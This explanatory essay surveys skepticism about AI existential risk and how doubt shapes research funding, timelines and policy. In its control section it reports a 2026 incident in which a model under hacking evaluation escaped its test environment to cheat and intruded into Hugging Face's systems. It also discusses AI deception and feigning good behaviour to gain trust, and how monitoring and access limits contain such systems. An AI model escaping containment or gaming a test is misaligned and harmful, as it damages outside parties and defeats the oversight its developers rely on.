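# Skepticism about AI risk among researchers and the public, and its effect on research priorities

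## What doubting AI risk means and how it can affect research

In May 2023, many of the best-known people in artificial intelligence (AI) signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others in the field think this worry has no basis. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

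AI risk skepticism is doubt that advanced AI poses a catastrophic danger, or that the danger deserves priority now. Such doubt may affect how much money and talent go into preventing the harm. The effect depends on what a person doubts, because the term covers several largely unrelated beliefs.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that there is no agreed precise definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several. OpenAI's charter stresses economic impact, while many expert surveys ask about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and tests ten mental abilities, including memory and reasoning;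 GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Field used a stricter definition in his survey, requiring systems to be better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Two people who expect the same progress in AI can therefore give very different dates for AGI.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the term "AGI" is still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't tell which step took them into the cloud, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. In this comparison, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, is the air above the cloud.

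Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) narrow the term to extinction, because most of the public argument is about extinction. They describe two routes to it. The first is accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to design a deadly pathogen. The second, which gets more attention in the literature, is an AI system pursuing its own goals against human interests. The argument is roughly that people find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas did, and that whatever goal a capable system ends up with, it has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. If the system can also improve its own abilities, it may quickly become more capable than its makers, who would then notice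 that its goal is wrong too late to correct it.

Alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. AI safety research is broader and includes any work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes evaluating systems, assessing how people might lose control of them, and methods for verifying that a system works as specified. The number of safety researchers depends on which of this work is counted. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs.

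### Six kinds of doubt

Field uses a scheme from Yampolskiy to sort most objections into technical objections and objections about priorities. Six narrower categories are more useful for tracing how the objections affect research.

Many doubters think that advanced AI is far off. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which catalogues skeptics' objections and rejects nearly all of them, cites critics who put superintelligence hundreds or even thousands of years away. A person can hold this view and still accept every step of the argument about runaway goals.

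Some skeptics make the much stronger claim that machines will never reach human-level intelligence. They often say that AI cannot be conscious or cannot have "true" intelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that the danger depends on what a system can do and what its goals are, whether or not it is conscious. This answers the objection about consciousness, but not the separate claim that capabilities will stall.

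Another reason for doubt is the belief that people will stay in control. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as an argument from checkpoints: before a superintelligence could threaten anyone, people would have to build it, let it run without human help, perhaps give it access to weapons, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues accept that the early checkpoints are real but put little trust in the later ones, since a superintelligence could manipulate people and markets to get what it needs. Their reply assumes a system with very wide powers, and many doubters dispute that assumption. Among the 111 experts in Field's survey, those who believed AI can always be turned off also tended to believe that future AI will be a tool without drives of its own.

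Some people accept that AI could be dangerous but doubt that anyone can do useful safety work yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that proposing specific safeguards was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio addresses a similar objection, which compares safety work to writing airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and admits that he "used to think exactly like this". He changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, so his doubt had rested largely on how far off he thought superhuman AI was.

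A person may also believe that AI risk is real but that other problems matter more. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list climate change, pandemics and war among these problems, along with present harms from AI itself. Facts about AI alone cannot settle whether other problems matter more, because that depends on how they compare with AI risk.

Finally, some doubt that people who warn about AI risk are sincere. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) combines this suspicion with the previous objection, describing the existential-risk thesis as an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power, inflated by a financial bubble. The two views don't always occur together. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* calls the evidence for a path to AGI flimsy, yet describes the people who worry about it as well-meaning. A proven ulterior motive would give listeners a reason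 to put less weight on a particular person's word, but it would not change the size of the danger.

### Skepticism and dismissal

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy separate "denialists", who think AI's dangers are negligible, from "skeptics", who accept some danger but doubt its extent. This distinction sorts people by their conclusions, so a researcher who studied the arguments for years and concluded that the dangers are negligible would count as a denialist. It seems fairer to sort people by how they reached their conclusions, using "dismissal" for setting the question aside without examining the arguments and "reasoned skepticism" for examining them and remaining unpersuaded, however firmly.

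Tone is a poor guide to whether a skeptic is dismissing AI risk or arguing against it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has compared existential-risk claims to religion, which sounds dismissive, but *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument behind the comparison. Andreessen holds that untestable claims are not science, and that the feared machine is a contradiction because it would be clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to be derailed by a software bug. Critics can check those premises and reject them, which they can't do with a polite remark that AI risk belongs in the movies.

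Dismissing AI risk is sometimes reasonable. Nobody has time to study every prediction of doom, and the appearance of the people making one is some evidence of its credibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conceded this in a 2017 reply to the critic Maciej Cegłowski, but added that appearances should count for much less once a person has heard the arguments. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a skeptic has heard them. Swoboda and colleagues note that critics have seldom made their case in academic journals and have mostly used interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, which leave little room to explain their reasoning.

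### From belief to research

Doubt about AI risk could affect research through four channels, of which funders are the most direct. A foundation that considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely will probably fund something else, and some funders explicitly compare problems. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, first created the ranking method described in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

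Doubt affects research more slowly through careers and peer review. A student whose supervisor calls safety research premature may choose another thesis. A reviewer who regards the subject as science fiction may reject a paper that its author needed to get a job. If this happens often, the effect compounds, because today's students become the next decade's supervisors and reviewers. The process could also run in reverse. Ord suggested in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some early research might be worth doing mainly because it would give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers.

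Public and press attention can bring in recruits and donors and put pressure on politicians. Bengio says people asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risk because it would "suck all the air out of the room" and leave no attention for present harms.

Governments pay for research directly and can also create demand for it by requiring companies to test their systems. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher public spending against catastrophes, even without special concern for the far future. A government that doubts the risk will not reach that conclusion from the same analysis. But a decision against regulation does not necessarily reflect doubt. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, he cited the burden on the state's companies and the bill's neglect of smaller models,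 and someone quite worried about extinction could have given either reason.

### A formula for priority

The 80,000 Hours guide multiplies three things: how much good solving a problem would do, what fraction of it a doubling of effort would solve, and how little effort it receives at present. For a harm that may never happen, one can write this as

priority = (probability of the harm × its size × share that work could prevent) ÷ effort already spent

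The division accounts for diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so the next dollar usually achieves less in a crowded field. "Share" here means the part of the expected harm that would disappear if effort doubled.

In a hypothetical example with invented round numbers, two people agree that an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, that the world has spent $1 billion on preventing it, and that another $1 billion would remove a tenth of the risk. One thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, and the other thinks it is 10%. Either could instead give the additional $1 billion to fight a disease that is certain to kill 10 million people.

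| | Probability | Deaths | Share prevented | Already spent | Expected lives saved by the next $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to the doubter | 0.1% | 8 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 800,000 |
| AI, according to the worried person | 10% | 8 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 80 million |
| The disease | 100% | 10 million | 10% | $1 billion | 1 million |

The doubter funds work on the disease and the worried person funds AI safety, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. But the doubter's choice is close. If the world had spent only $500 million on AI safety so far, the same 0.1% probability would give 1.6 million lives saved per $1 billion, and AI safety would be the better choice. Now keep the original spending figure, but suppose the doubter also thinks that safety work can achieve almost nothing yet and lowers the share from 10% to 0.1%. The result drops to 8,000 lives,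 and work on the disease is clearly the better choice. Doubts about possibility and control lower the probability, while doubt about whether useful work can be done lowers the share. Because the harm is so large, a low probability is often not enough to rule out funding AI safety without some other doubt.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) presents an economic model in which a low enough risk justifies no spending. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a 1% risk, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. With a 0.5%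 risk, the figure is 8.3%. With a 0.1% risk, it is zero, because the safety gained from even the first dollar is worth less than the consumption given up. These figures give no weight to future generations; including them would lower the level of risk at which spending becomes worthwhile. The results also depend heavily on how effective spending is assumed to be. When Jones varies those assumptions widely across 10 million simulations, about a third end in zero spending, though the average is 8.1% of GDP.

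Both calculations can mislead. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how little effort a problem receives. 80,000 Hours itself says in its guide that neglect is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. If researchers avoided AI safety because they looked into it and found nothing useful to do, the field's small size would be a warning to funders rather than an opportunity. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century is as dangerous as this one, surviving this one gives humanity only a short reprieve.

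### Whether the work can wait

Someone who believes that AGI is fifty years away has a reason to give safety work lower priority today only if that work would be just as good when done later. If the danger is thirty years away and the necessary research takes ten years, funders can wait twenty years and lose nothing. But if the research takes thirty years because each result depends on the one before, they need to start immediately.

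The best argument for waiting comes from a 2014 essay by Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously. He wrote that people see distant threats poorly, and that a researcher who starts early may spend a decade on the wrong risk or on something mainstream AI research would have done anyway. He found it plausible that specific technical research at that time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

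But Ord also named kinds of work that lose value with delay. It is better to correct a wrong course early. Skills and organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner, and an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to proceed in stages, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He advised doing different work first, rather than none, at a time when surveyed experts gave 2040 as their median date for human-level AI. His 2026 essay adds examples with long lead times, such as founding a research field and completing a PhD. Bengio makes the same point about government, since laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place.

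In Jones's model, moving the danger from ten years away to twenty cuts the optimal yearly spending from 15.8% of GDP to 10.2%. But total spending over the whole period rises from about 1.6 years' worth of GDP to about 2.

All of this assumes that someone knows when AGI will arrive. Ord's median estimate for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He compares an official who picks the comfortable end of such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that forecasts more than ten years out are almost useless for policy, so governments with limited resources should hesitate to divert them to risks that nobody can quantify. That is a serious reason to prefer problems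 with better data, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because if nobody can forecast more than ten years ahead, nobody can be confident that AGI is more than ten years away.

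## The case that advanced AI is far off or will remain an ordinary technology

Nobody can predict with much confidence when AGI will arrive, but many researchers believe they have good reason to think it is far off. Some expect that even very capable AI will change the world no faster than electricity or the internet did. People often hold both views, but neither requires the other. Someone could expect AI to outdo every mathematician next year and still think that hospitals and courts will need decades to make full use of it. The events of 2026 weakened the case for long timelines much more than the case for slow change.

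### Early promises

AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own success. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress on thinking machines in two months, and later enthusiasts made similar mistakes. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which did not happen.

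In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this history to climbing a mountain. Researchers climb towards what looks like the summit, then find that the mountain goes on. One such apparent summit was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that by 2025 language models could arguably pass the test, but without most of the abilities people expected to come with it.

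This history is a good reason to distrust a confident date. It is weaker evidence that AGI is still far away, because people tend to remember the forecasts that were too early more than those that were too late, and there were many examples of late forecasts in 2026.

### Objections to language models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has given some of the most detailed technical reasons for doubt. He expects machines to match people eventually, but he has called large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI.

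One of his arguments concerns accumulating errors. An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on those before it. Suppose every token has the same small probability *e* of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still right at the end is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an irrecoverable error, a 1,000-token answer comes out right 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption that errors are irrecoverable fails if a model can notice a mistake and go back. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the best AI systems had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people three hours. Such tasks usually require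 far more than 5,000 tokens, so errors can't be accumulating as the calculation predicts.

LeCun also argues that text carries too little information about the world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves deliver roughly 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the training text of the largest LLMs at the time. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed that AI should learn a "world model", an internal simulation it can use to predict the results of its actions and plan. The byte comparison is loose, because much of what reaches the eye is repetition and people born blind learn to reason well without it. But AI's success in mathematics is only weak evidence against him, because a proof can be correct regardless of what the physical world is like.

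LeCun therefore considers work on controlling superintelligence premature. He wrote in 2024 that people should first have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat.

Many of his colleagues share his doubts about scale. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, so respondents could doubt that route and still expect AGI soon by another. The meaning of "current methods" has also become less clear. Todd credits recent progress to larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer computation before each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Some of the 76% might count one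 of these as the addition they thought scaling needed.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long held that neural networks become unreliable when a problem differs too much from their training data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that AI would need explicit symbolic reasoning in addition to neural networks. He returned to the subject of extinction in September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus defended the former employee against personal attacks and accepted that he could testify to what people inside the companies believe, but told readers not to worry about the five-year scenario. Marcus still thinks AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

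Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gave a more sweeping response to the same warnings in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. "We have no idea how to create such machines", he writes of superintelligence, and he doubts that anyone knows whether they are possible. The companies expect their models to program better versions of themselves, but Newport thinks this avoids the question of how to build superintelligence. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus and never explains how anyone would clone one.

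A safety researcher who shares Newport's low opinion of LLMs answered him in the comments. The researcher argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the optimists expected it to take 5 years and the skeptics 15, it would be sensible to talk about fences. This seems a fair answer to Newport's complaint about planning, though it assumes the experts are right about what is possible. Newport also wrote in the earlier essay that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, but the three-hour software tasks have made that claim out of date.

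In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, gives a reason to expect AI self-improvement to level off. He describes a programmer who cuts a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second. Further work can't reduce the time below zero. Most processes do level off eventually, but the example doesn't show where AI would, and a limit far above human ability would not be very reassuring.

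### How a normal technology spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, so their argument doesn't depend on a limit on capabilities. They ask instead how a new capability comes to affect the world. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI's effects to be very large but to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the development and spread of AI into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as LLMs. Companies turn the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and whole industries eventually reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does not raise the limits on later stages.

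Building a product is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their developers needed more than twenty years because they could move the cars into harder traffic only once they were safe enough in easier traffic. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, debating Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, describes two delays in his account: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may be unwilling to be test subjects.

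Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, because tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like actual jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam relies heavily on recall of the law, which language models are very good at, while lawyers spend much of their time on work such as preparing filings, which has no answer key.

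Customers then have to trust the product. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals, insurers and courts cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that such institutions mostly still use decades-old statistical techniques to make predictions about individuals.

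Even where little can go wrong, organisations change slowly. American factories saw few productivity gains from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. By August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

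The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, disputes most of this. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* it rejects both slow diffusion and strict speed limits. Another critique, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, objects to the name. It cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee company heads handing most of their big decisions to AI systems, which few people would call normal. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that "normal" refers to the way change happens, however strange the result.

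### Control without superintelligence

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about safety is largely separate from their argument about the economy, so a reader can accept one without the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think withholding that power is easier. An organisation can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic stops, as engineers already do with other software. Firms also have a commercial reason to take care. Uber's self-driving unit and its rival Cruise had worse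 safety records than Waymo, and both left the business. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently because harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow.

They also respond to the King Midas problem by arguing that a system that took orders too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

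A system that behaves well to gain trust is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by testing models, examining their internal workings and strengthening defences outside them. They expect AI to help with detection as much as with deception. Their opponents doubt this for a system far more capable than its testers, and the system's record on easy tasks would not resolve that doubt.

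Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and better measurements would reveal which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, since no observation made today could settle it. Calling misalignment speculative in this sense is a reason to do research, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero.

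### What they would have researchers and governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on AI's risks, but they would spend much of it differently. They think safety researchers focus too much on what models could do and too little on what happens once people use them. For example, researchers know very little about how criminals actually use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that researchers who disagree about the danger work together on projects designed to find out who is right.

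Narayanan and Kapoor would not set priorities the way 80,000 Hours and Jones do, by multiplying probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no record of AI catastrophes and no agreed model for predicting them, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A funder still has to divide a budget, and giving nothing to work on misalignment amounts to treating its probability as very low. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to prefer policies that would help regardless of who turns out to be right.

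They therefore want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their proposals include systems for reporting accidents, protection for whistleblowers, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to confine powerful AI to a few organisations by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. Such measures, they argue, would concentrate the market and make everyone's safety depend on a barrier that a single leak could break. They acknowledge that spreading powerful models widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to encourage wide access cautiously and be ready to change course.

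In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan defended the view that AI is an ordinary technology against the journalist Derek Thompson, who had questioned it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought that dangers in cybersecurity and biology justified extraordinary government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They propose helping hospitals, schools and power grids use AI to find their own weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They expect restrictions to delay the dangers by only a few months, since open models follow closely behind the best closed ones.

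### Forecasts and results

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He included his own, which had been more bullish than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
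| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

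Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The much-mocked *AI 2027* scenario was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

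Forecasting errors for 2025 alone were less lopsided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 on a cybersecurity test. Much of the large error therefore came in 2026, including among people who were paying close attention. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisited predictions from mid-January and found that one on software tasks already looked too conservative by early March.

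The greatest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 for their difficulty and importance. Their estimate was 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

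Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that most of these are benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss because Mazeika and colleagues built it from real paid freelance projects and measured how often a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) introduced the test, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The model still failed on more than half the projects, and freelance projects come with clearer briefs than most jobs do. But the gap between test scores and paid work narrowed a great deal in those 13 months.

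These results refute the claim that abilities such as original mathematics were decades away. They do not show when AGI will arrive, since it requires competence across nearly everything, but they remove the most common reason for expecting it late, which was that progress would be slow. Anyone who was postponing safety work for that reason now needs a different argument for doing so.

### Slow adoption

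In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their timelines are slow "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because organisations take time to change. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect anyone's opinion of their thesis.

The economic figures mostly fit their view. *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters predicted.

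But a quarter of businesses using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release isn't obviously slow compared with the nearly 40 years factories took to profit from electricity. The AI companies' revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected, and spending of $100 billion a year suggests that customers use AI substantially. That spending may be concentrated in a few industries, such as software, which would fit both the adoption and revenue figures. So far the evidence favours gradual change across the whole economy, but it comes from a period when the most capable systems were only months old.

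If no breakthrough counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, it needs some other test. They made one prediction that others can check, which is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes. In mid-2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best forecasting bots by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

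Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, doubted that language models could compete, but he changed his mind a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of a limit near human performance has narrowly survived. It would gain support if the bots stay level with professional forecasters, but if the bots pull clearly ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about one of their own examples. They also say in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

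### Control after the Hugging Face intrusion

Fast progress alone does not refute the claim that people can keep capable systems under control, but an incident in July 2026 is more direct evidence against it. OpenAI was testing how well a model could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop it from trying. To cheat on the test, the model broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

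Kaplan regards this as support for his view that machines have no goals of their own, since the model finished its task and reported the results. That is true, but the King Midas argument requires only a system that pursues an assigned goal by means its makers did not want, and this one did. Newport blames OpenAI's recklessness, and compares the test to releasing experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He considers superintelligence a fairy tale and expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort rather than catastrophe, but he still wants the government to intervene.

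The incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when organisations deploy AI, not when they develop it. A developer's own experiment harmed an outside company before any customer had adopted the system, so the checks that come with slow adoption did not apply. Their advice about defences is better supported, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies repaired the flaws the model had used.

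## The case that extinction warnings distract from present harms or serve companies

Many critics of extinction warnings care less about whether the danger is real than about the warnings' effects. The distraction argument is that attention to extinction takes money, talent and political time away from people whom AI already harms. The self-interest argument is that AI companies benefit because the warnings advertise their products or invite rules that favour large firms. Critics often make both arguments together, but the two need different evidence, because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it crowds out work on present harms such as biased hiring software.

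### The objections of 2023

The distraction argument predates ChatGPT's fame. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a version of it in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She wrote that effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems.

The argument reached a much wider audience the following spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced models, and a week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* that AI development should be shut down. Hinton left Google in early May to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by the heads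 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others.

Researchers who worked on present harms objected almost at once. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors answered the pause letter on 31 March. In June Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said it drew people away from problems they could start working on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October that such talk "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

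The journal *Nature* joined them with a June editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial also argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits the technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial as dismissive of existential risk.

Critics object partly because extinction warnings can affect which rules governments write. Raji has described a "fallacy of functionality", the assumption that an AI product does what its seller claims. Face recognition software that works badly, for example, can lead police to arrest the wrong person. A regulator concerned with such failures will make sellers prove that their products work, while one concerned with superintelligence will look for systems that are too capable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, similarly want attention to move from the worst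 imaginable outcome to how organisations use AI.

Some groups that make this case also take long-term risks seriously. One is AlgorithmWatch, which argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that AGI and superintelligence receive outsized attention when existing models already need urgent governance.

In 2023, few critics explained how extinction warnings would distract people from present harms. Four AI researchers writing in *Noema* that July came closest. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on one thing. That is plausible, but it doesn't identify which topics lose attention. A newspaper might make room for a story about extinction by dropping one about football rather than one about algorithmic bias. The extinction story might also make readers more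 curious about AI in general, including its present harms.

### How donors and a small community built a field

The best evidence that money and social ties have shaped the debate comes from sociology. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., *First Monday*, 2024) describes the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper studies four places where the community forms its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

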